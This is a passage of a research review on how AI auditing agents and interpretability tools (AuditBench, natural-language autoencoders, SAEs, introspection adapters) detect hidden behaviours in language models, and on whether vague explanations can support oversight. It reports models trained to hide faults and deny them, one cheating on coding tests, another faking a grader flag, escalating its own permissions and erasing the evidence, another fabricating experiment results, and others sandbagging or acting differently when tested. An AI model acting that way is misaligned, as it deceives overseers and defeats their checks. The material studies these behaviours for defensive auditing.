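Explanations can therefore become both more specific and more accurate, most clearly when each claim is tested on the subject model or when the training answers are known to be correct. But the gains are partial. Even with SAEExplainer's labels, about 42% of the texts in the Llama test failed to activate the feature strongly, as did 73% in one layer of Gemma-2-27B. An auditor who requires both detail and high accuracy will have no qualifying explanation for many features and activations.

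For some of the remaining cases, a general answer may be better than none. If ten answers name six different plants, the vote on the exact word fails, but all ten support "a plant". An explainer could report the most specific level at which its answers agree, as the image classifier discussed earlier does when it outputs "dog" because it can't identify the breed. None of these studies tested such a rule, and the explainer's answers would still need to be compared across other models or features, since it might give "a plant" for all of them.

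## What vague findings cost in tests of automated auditing

Vague explanations do the most harm when an auditor relies on them and misses a problem. Researchers can measure this by training a hidden behaviour into a model, giving an auditing agent various tools, and counting how often the agent finds it. Two such tests from 2026 suggest that poor tool output causes some failures, but that agents also miss behaviours when their tools have produced good evidence.

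### How AuditBench scores an audit

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each of 14 hidden behaviours appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had observed the behaviour. Each model was also trained not to confess, in one of two ways. The weaker training only showed models conversations without admissions, while the stronger training also penalised admissions.

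The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked whether any of the agent's ten predictions matched the hidden behaviour, under instructions that "vague or general observations are not sufficient". The agent was given a similar warning. A prediction that the model is biased therefore did not count as a match, even if it was true.

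The scoring didn't penalize wrong predictions either, so the agent had good reason to make specific guesses. But the success rates don't distinguish runs that were vague about the right behaviour from runs that missed it. In a real audit, people might follow up a vague lead, so a score that gives it no credit may overstate how much vagueness harms an audit.

### What helped the agent

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This and the other rates below come from a revised version of the study. Sheshadri and colleagues had found a fault in the data for the stronger training, so they retrained the affected models and reran every experiment.

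Three of the added tools prompted the model in different ways. Prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue ordinary text outside the chat format. In the basic version of each tool, the agent wrote the prompts. In the assisted version, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, optionally guided by a hint from the agent.

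| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three prompting tools, basic version | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, assisted version | 51.6% |
| User sampling, assisted version | 53.2% |
| Text completion, assisted version | 58.0% |

Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with weaker training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. When asked to continue ordinary text, the document-trained models may have reproduced parts of their training documents. An auditor can't count on this with a real model, which may never have been trained on a description of its own fault.

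Five other tools read or altered the model's activations. They included labelled SAE features, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. With the weaker training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and by 3.8 on models trained on conversations.

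The average gain across all four groups is close to zero, partly because one tool, steering towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The other four tools must have averaged about 38% or 39%, roughly three points better than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from SAEs for any group, so most of this gain came from other tools.

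The agent also never saw the most generic SAE labels. A language model first removed labels about punctuation, single words and ordinary assistant behaviour, and a second filter dropped positions in the text where the remaining labels had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues added these filters because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use, so an unfiltered list would probably have helped even less.

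### Two sets of labels

In one case, broad feature labels helped a great deal. The model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. It had learned this bias from documents, with the weaker training. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE labels. The labels concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. They did not describe the bias, but they led the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the model's answers revealed it.

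If the labels made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case out of many because a tool had made a difference, so it isn't typical. SAEs also weren't the best tool for it. Runs with the activation oracle succeeded 14 times out of 16, and those with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion succeeded 15 times each.

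In the other case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems it couldn't solve by writing code that contained the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. One SAE label, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", was more specific than AI governance, but the agent asked only "generic questions about puzzles and coding problems" and missed the behaviour.

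The difference seems to depend on whether the obvious next question brings out the behaviour, since the specificity of the labels doesn't explain it. An agent that reads "AI governance" will ask about AI laws, and the model's answer will show its bias. But if the label is "competitive programming", the agent will ask for a program, and the model will probably write a normal one because it cheats only on impossible problems. To catch the cheating, the agent had to think of setting an impossible problem and then check whether the code really solved it.

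The earlier measure of information, log₂(N/k), counts only how many cases a label rules out, but an auditor also needs to know what to try next. The label "AI governance" fits more features than the programming label does, yet it makes it much easier for the agent to find a useful test.

This explanation rests on only two cases, which also differ in other ways. The labels about criticism of governments hinted at the direction of the bias, while nothing in the programming label suggests cheating. The SAE tool also returned features only from the subject model. Its prompts were about things like hidden goals, so labels about programming contests may have been surprising. The agent could have told whether the labels were unusual if it had been able to compare them with those for an ordinary copy of Llama.

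### Three ways for an audit to fail

An audit can fail because a tool's output is vague, because the agent neglects good output, or because the agent can't turn good output into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues ran two checks, without the agent, that help to separate these causes. For one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the hidden behaviour and judged whether each piece of output would help an auditor discover it. Its instructions ruled out vague terms "consistent with many possible quirks". For the other, Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's output at once and made ten predictions without questioning the model. Together with the agent's own result, the checks suggest where a failure arose:

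| Judge finds strong evidence in the output | Haiku names the behaviour from the output | Agent names the behaviour | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Vague or missing evidence |
| Yes | No | No | Evidence not turned into a hypothesis |
| Yes | Yes | No | Agent neglected the tool or lost its way |

Several tools did well in these checks but didn't improve the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give examples of its causes but don't sort the failed runs by cause. Their checks would be an imperfect way to sort them, because a "no" from the judge can mean that the evidence is missing or easy to overlook, not just that it is vague. A judge that already knows the answer may also see more in the output than an auditor would. For SAEs and oracles, the checks used activations from a single prompt, while the agent received output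 from 50.

The clearest evidence is for neglect, as the agent never used basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In models trained on documents, the agent with the basic version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the assisted version reliably uncovered. Both versions give the same kind of access to the model, so much of the difference must come from how many prompts the agent tried and how varied they were. Differences in prompting can't explain the poor results with SAEs, because that tool needs no prompts from the agent and returns everything in one call.

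A tool can also draw the agent away from methods that work. In one setting, the agent could read summaries of conversations between the subject model and Petri, an open-source program that tests models in scripted scenarios. The summaries helped it find a model's habit of deferring to users who are wrong, with 41 successes in 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with chat alone.

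The best example of agents failing to form the right hypothesis involves a model that becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. The evidence was specific and correct, so vagueness can't have caused the failure.

It's harder to isolate failures caused by vague output. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that the oracle's answers were "sometimes too general or noisy" to move an investigation forward, but they didn't say how many runs failed for this reason. Their observation fits the earlier finding that about half of one oracle's answers were vague. The programming case is also ambiguous, because the failure might have been avoided either by a better label that mentioned cheating or by a better agent that thought of it without help.

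### A hidden motive behind many behaviours

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could help an agent find the single cause of dozens of odd behaviours. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had built for an earlier game, in which four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study of the reward models used in preference training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

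The auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause and as many of the individual behaviours as it could. A report could list many odd behaviours, but it won only if it established that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA on the reply. The NLA's text then described the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar.

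The advantage is large, but even with an NLA the agent failed at least 85% of the time. The grading may have favoured the NLA somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the grader from an earlier study and added a rule that gave more credit to evidence from a model's internals. They say the old grader undervalued such evidence, and they tuned the new one until it agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports.

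It's also unclear how much of the NLA's text came from the activations. The invented documents were not in the NLA's training data, but it began as a copy of the subject model, which had learned from them. The NLA could therefore have produced the Oxford study from its own weights, much as the oracle in the censorship test could draw on knowledge it shared with Qwen. A correct answer is useful to an auditor looking for the cause either way, but the result is weaker evidence that the NLA reads activations accurately.

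SAEs didn't reliably improve the results. They gave the agent features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents, so it had little chance to learn that idea. In an earlier study, an SAE helped agents succeed only when its training data included the documents.

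The SAE's output was therefore too specific for the task, and the winning description was more general. "Known reward model biases" covers dozens of behaviours but isn't generic, because it would be false of almost any other model. An auditor can learn more from a general description than from an accurate detail if the description connects many details and fits few other models.

NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. The explanations also depended on the layer. The NLA whose explanations mentioned reward models read activations from just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs trained on activations about two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had used only that layer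 would have seen the biases without their cause.

### When the evidence is there and the agent looks elsewhere

In other runs of the same test, the agent could also search training data. NLAs again raised the win rate when the agent had all of the data. Search worked well by itself when the agent had only the data from the first stage, which included the invented documents, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with only this data also did better than agents with all of it.

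The full data contained everything in the smaller set, so in this last result the agent failed despite having the evidence it needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agent expected the fault to come from later training, so it mostly searched the data from that training when it had it. When it had only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

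The comparison between NLAs and SAEs used the same agent and subject model, so the difference in win rates without training data must come from what the tools gave the agent. AuditBench has no comparison that isolates the effect of vague output, because its tools differ in many ways at once.

More material doesn't reliably help other auditing agents either. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave an agent running Petri a codebase or transcripts of the subject model's past behaviour. The transcripts had no convincing benefit, and in some cases the agent elicited less of the target behaviour when it had the codebase.

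### Tools that name behaviours but not their cause

A later method produced almost the opposite result to the NLA's. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes such models describe their own behaviour. They tested it on a copy of the reward-model test built on Llama 3.3 70B. Across 100 general questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases with the add-on and 2 without it. None of the answers given with the add-on mentioned trying to please a reward model.

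The add-on had learned to report one behaviour per model, which may be why it listed habits without connecting them. The two studies used different subject models and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, an auditor might want both tools, one to find the behaviours and the other to suggest what they have in common.

On AuditBench, the add-on raised the agent's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method tested. It gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%). The agent is only partly responsible for the gap between 89% and 59%, since a correct answer that appears only once among many wrong ones is hard to recognise.

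Shenoy and colleagues also show that a vague report can still be useful. They tested the add-on with two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. It never identified either model's exact hidden behavior, but 33.0% of its answers mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that don't underperform. A single vague answer is weak evidence, since it only about doubles the odds of underperformance. Without the rate for other models, an auditor couldn't tell whether the answer was evidence at all.

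### Where an auditor reads, and whether there is anything to find

Some of the vagueness may come from reading activations at the wrong tokens. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran NLAs on every token of transcripts from four datasets, producing 4.7 million explanations. On three datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of explanations concerned the threat an auditor would look for, such as a concealed word or an instruction planted by an attacker.

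An auditor who reads eight random tokens would therefore have between a 10% and a 94% chance of finding at least one relevant explanation, if the tokens are independent. Choosing tokens by their place in the conversation works much better. On those three datasets, reading the best 5% of tokens achieved 95.8% of the success rate of reading all of them. But the rule for choosing tokens came from labelled examples of the same kind of threat, which an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model won't have.

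An agent may also fail because the model hardly shows the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested seven of the AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, selected for how clearly they showed their hidden behaviour. Some of the other Qwen versions may show theirs only weakly, so anyone who uses them to test a tool could blame the tool for a failure caused by the weak behaviour. This wouldn't affect the rates above, which come from the Llama versions, because all of those showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

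Kane and colleagues' own method may be able to use a broad lead. They train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster. The examples only had to be on a related topic. For the model opposed to AI regulation, they used answers that dismissed safety checks and favoured rapid deployment of AI. When they trained about 10% to 20% of the adjustable parameters, the AuditBench model learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen in all seven cases.

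A label such as "AI governance" might therefore be enough to set up a test, even if the agent can't guess the exact behaviour. But Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and the auditor would still have to choose which topics to try.

### What stronger agents would change

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and much stronger agents now exist. A stronger agent would probably use its tools more fully and form better hypotheses, so the gap that Sheshadri and colleagues found may already have narrowed. They noted that the advantage of the assisted tools may shrink as agents improve. None of the follow-up studies discussed here repeated AuditBench with a stronger agent.

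Better agents may also gain less from the tools. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language, the period of a book or the age of a blog's author. Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself, for almost every way of asking the question. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA had less to add. In the study of edited prompts, strong predictors gained nothing from an oracle, an NLA or SAE features.

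Repeating AuditBench with a stronger agent would help separate the causes of failure. If the agent found the programming model's cheating from the same labels, the labels were adequate and Haiku had failed to use them. If it found the cheating equally often without the labels, they added nothing. The test would also need new behaviours, because the list of 14 is now public. An agent that had learned the list in training could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than Haiku did with any tool.

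## Whether human oversight can rest on general descriptions

In a test such as *AuditBench*, researchers know what is wrong with the model, so they can count the audits that missed it. People who oversee a real model don't know what they should be finding. They often read another model's summary of explainers' descriptions, and must decide whether to investigate further or release the model. Whether general descriptions are good enough for this decision depends largely on what else the overseers can check.

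### The case against relying on them

An overseer who can't inspect the subject model can test a description only if it rules something out. "The model is working out how to reply" is compatible with anything the model does next. "The model believes that the user is Russian" is riskier, because it suggests that the model may reply in Russian even after someone removes the obvious cues. The same point holds for judging whether a model is dangerous:

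new odds of danger = old odds × p(description | dangerous) / p(description | safe)

If explainers would write a description equally often about dangerous and safe models, reading it doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous, however accurate the description is.

Broad descriptions can also give harmful and harmless states the same name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when measuring evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They had a language model grade NLA text for signs of awareness. The main difficulty was separating text about being tested from text that only described a task's format or subject. They counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness because GPQA is a set of science questions for testing models, but they did not count "Indian chemistry exam format". The grader agreed with two of the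 researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, so the distinction is workable when the text keeps such details, but no grader could have made it if both explanations had read only "exam question".

A later summary can't restore the missing detail. Suppose that X is a fact about the subject model, Y is an explainer's description and Z is a summary written from Y alone. The data-processing inequality states that:

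I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I is mutual information, which is pointwise mutual information averaged over all cases. The proof adds up what Y and Z together reveal about X, in two different orders:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term is zero, because a summary written from Y alone adds no information about X once Y is known. The second term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

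Suppose that 10 of 1,000 features help a model deceive users. An explainer gives the label "deception" to 40 features, the 10 harmful ones and 30 others that are active on detective stories or fraud law. A second model then summarises the labels and puts "deception" into a group of 200 features called "social behaviour". The table shows how much each description reveals about whether a randomly chosen feature is harmful.

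| Description of the harmful features | Features it covers | Share that are harmful | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label that fits only them | 10 | 100% | 0.081 bits |
| "Deception" | 40 | 25% | 0.048 bits |
| "Social behaviour" | 200 | 5% | 0.024 bits |
| "Language processing" | 1,000 | 1% | 0 bits |

The amounts are small because harmful features are rare, so an overseer with no information could call every feature harmless and almost always be right. The label "deception" keeps 60% of the available information, and the summary keeps 29%. A more capable model could write a better summary of the same labels, but that summary could never provide more than 0.048 bits.

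However, the inequality applies only if the summary's author works from the labels alone. Someone who rereads the texts that activate a feature, or experiments on the model, gets new information.

### The case for using them to decide where to look

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to form hypotheses, then testing these with other methods that may take more resources. They note that researchers starting an audit have only vague ideas about why a model did something, so it's hard to know what to ask an activation oracle. An NLA doesn't need a question, and a subject that appears in its text unprompted is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because an oracle that is asked whether a model has inferred that the user is Russian could guess.

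A broad description may be enough for this purpose. In the example above, an overseer who checks all 40 features labelled "deception" will find all 10 harmful ones. If the label is only "social behaviour", the overseer has to check 200 features to find the same 10. That takes longer, but a specific label that is wrong could lead the overseer to skip a harmful feature.

The best real example is the investigation of why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In the Russian case mentioned earlier, the NLA's text referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", the word in the prompt that looked like the cause. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

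They then counted the languages named in the NLA's text for five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently, well before the model began to write in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't mentioning foreign languages indiscriminately. Because the reply language often came up before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected that training had taught the model to look for a user's "real" language. They later found the half-translated training examples described earlier.

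The NLA's theme was broad but not generic, because in each transcript it pointed to one language and excluded the others. The NLA could also be wrong about details without affecting the conclusion, since anyone at Anthropic could read the faulty training data. But this is one success that the researchers chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such leads fail. Karvonen and colleagues found that language models could often guess the causes in the published cases without an NLA.

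Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs on a second problem that they traced to training data. Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, although its working kept arriving at 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with incorrect answers, so here the NLA helped them examine an existing idea.

### How Anthropic's audits use NLAs

Later audits have relied on NLAs to interpret behaviour that looks suspicious. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's text described this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of the same model found a way to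 give itself extra permissions on a computer, then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

In both cases, auditors could confirm the act from the transcript and needed the NLA only for the motive. The motive is harder to confirm, and it matters because a model tidying up its files and one hiding what it did may run the same commands.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a more systematic process. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts with the help of an NLA, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written or went beyond what its behaviour showed. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model,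 and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so the NLA helped to explain known problems more than to search for unknown ones.

In one example, auditors could check only part of the NLA's description. During a conversation about a browser game, the model wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively" about a strategy it had proposed. It had no tools for running code, so the claim was false. The NLA's text at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript confirms that no run took place, but not that the model knew it was making the result up.

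The card lists ten patterns, with names such as "Suppressing a material caveat", "Fabrication awareness" and "Awareness of wrongdoing". Anthropic concluded that they were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. The list alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be right. "Awareness of wrongdoing" would fit both a model that skips a permission check to finish a task and one that sabotages its user's work, so two models could have the same list but differ in how misaligned they are. Anthropic's reviewers could return to the transcripts, so the data-processing inequality does not limit them to the information in the list. Outside readers have only the ten names, a sentence or two on each, and two worked examples.

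Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internals. Without it, governments and independent testers may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about the risk of losing control of AI.

Claude is also investigating Claude, so the explainer and the subject model may share blind spots. The card reports that, in a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. This suggests that favouritism is a minor problem, but the test doesn't measure shared blind spots.

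Anthropic's newer scoring method guards against some generic findings. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 6 or more required the NLA or other tools to connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical reading of the system card.

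The post objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. The objection is strong because the patterns in the earlier card include both models that suspected a test and behaved well and models that suspected one and took an unauthorised action anyway. The statement that awareness influenced "a substantive choice" could describe either pattern. Readers can infer from the 43% figure that many of the test results may be unrepresentative, but not whether the model would behave worse outside the tests.

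Developers can also present general findings as main results. In the summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated it was aware these were "transgressive". This rules out the explanation that the model failed to notice it was breaking a rule. It doesn't establish whether the model expected the user to approve or expected not to be caught, and developers might respond differently to each.

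### The same trade-off in AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to describe flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques found more flaws than people who did not. The researchers also compared how well models could judge that an answer was flawed with how well they could state the flaw, and found that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into a critique. Activation oracles show much the same gap when their probabilities contain information that their written answers leave out.

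OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, described more errors, including some that didn't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained it partly on code into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. For naturally occurring errors, its critiques were preferred to human ones in 63% of comparisons. When the researchers made the critiques longer, they caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

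How much detail a critic should risk depends on the cost of each mistake. If a missed flaw costs M and a false alarm costs F, it's worth reporting a flaw that has probability p of being real when:

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a flaw is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the critic should report any flaw that is more than 1% likely. This favours specific guesses over vague ones, provided that someone can check them with little effort. If checking is slow, each false alarm does more harm, and the critic should report less.

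*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that had access to the whole codebase and could run code, so it could check a suspected problem before reporting it. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has a harder version of the problem. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. The opponent can then say only that one of the steps is wrong, which is true but generic, and the judge has no reason to believe it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed that one debater break a claim into smaller ones and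 the other assign each a probability instead of having to point to the error. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

This suggests that a vague doubt can be useful if an explainer expresses it as numbers that others can test. But the proof is about an idealised debate, and code can be tested by running it. Neither offers an obvious way to test an explainer's claim about a model's motives.

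### Whether the harm is common or rare

Much of the disagreement about general descriptions comes from different assumptions about what the overseer is looking for. Suppose a description appears in 90% of harmful transcripts and 4% of harmless ones. If one transcript in ten is harmful, about 71% of the transcripts with the description are harmful, so they are worth reading. If one in 10,000 is harmful, an overseer would read about 445 transcripts with the description for each harmful one.

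The 4% is roughly the rate of evaluation awareness that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in ordinary use. Their method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and the overseer's workload would vary greatly across that range.

Rare signals within a transcript are also a problem, because a general reading of a long transcript picks up persistent themes but dilutes brief ones. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing needed fewer explanations because they averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and explained the average. This made it easier to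 detect that Qwen3-8B had fabricated a result, because the signs of fabrication were spread over many tokens, but harder to recover secret words, which appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply.

To settle this question, researchers would need to hide a few harmful transcripts among many thousands of ordinary ones and count how many an overseer finds in a fixed number of hours. *AuditBench* and the NLA auditing test can't settle it, because every model in them has something for an auditor to find.

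### Whether an independent check exists

The case for general descriptions is strongest when overseers can confirm a lead without trusting the explainer. Auditors could look for faulty training data in the language-switching case and trace features in the rigged-calculator case. A high reconstruction score doesn't provide this kind of check, because false details often leave the score unchanged. Dingeto notes that it is nonetheless the main criterion NLA users apply.

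An auditor cannot look up whether a model was aware of being evaluated, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure of this awareness moved in the expected direction. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. When they added a direction to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its sense of being tested, the measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. More realistic prompts did not increase it on any of eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

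Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs identify activations without explaining them, but they accept that these results show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. That general description may be enough to warn an overseer that test results are unreliable, but not to establish what the model believes.

Researchers could test whether the descriptions help by giving one group of auditors the real NLA text for a transcript and another group the text for a different transcript, then counting how often each group finds a cause that other methods confirm. If the groups did equally well, the descriptions would be adding little to the auditors' own guesses. Researchers should also record every lead that an independent method refuted, since published case studies tend to leave these out.

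### Whether silence counts as reassurance

A general description does little harm if the overseer treats it as uninformative. But an overseer may take "the model is reasoning about the task" as evidence that nothing is wrong. In the study of edited prompts, for example, a language model concluded that there was no cause because an NLA had not mentioned one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a clear example of how an explanation can mislead by omission. In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the NLA measure detected less awareness than the model's replies showed. The researchers had sampled only 50 random tokens from replies thousands of tokens long. If a remark makes up 1% of a reply, 50 random tokens have about a 61% chance of missing it. Sampling wasn't the only cause, because even the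 tokens next to the remark produced NLA text with no sign of awareness. The researchers also warn that a model may hold information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour planted in training.

When an explainer reports no problem, how much this should reassure an overseer depends on how often the explainer would have reported a real one. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a problem, and the explainer wrongly reports a problem in 4% of the cases that have none. If it reports 90% of real problems, the absence of a report lowers the chance of a problem to about 0.5%. If it reports half of them, the chance falls to 2.7%, and if it reports only 10%, the chance barely falls, to 4.7%.

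This matters because developers do argue from what they haven't found. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives four grounds for considering severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment very unlikely. One is the alignment assessment, and the others concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and the training of the models themselves, so the argument doesn't rest on explanations alone. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes. Around this time, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The September system card attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which people can observe without an explainer.

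Researchers could estimate how often an explainer fails to mention a problem by planting known problems in models, including some unlike those used to develop the explainer, and counting the omissions. They could also show reviewers the same transcript with a bland description, with an explicit "nothing found" or with no description, and ask how likely they think a problem is. If reviewers think a problem is less likely when they see the bland description than when they see none, it would be safer to leave the description out.
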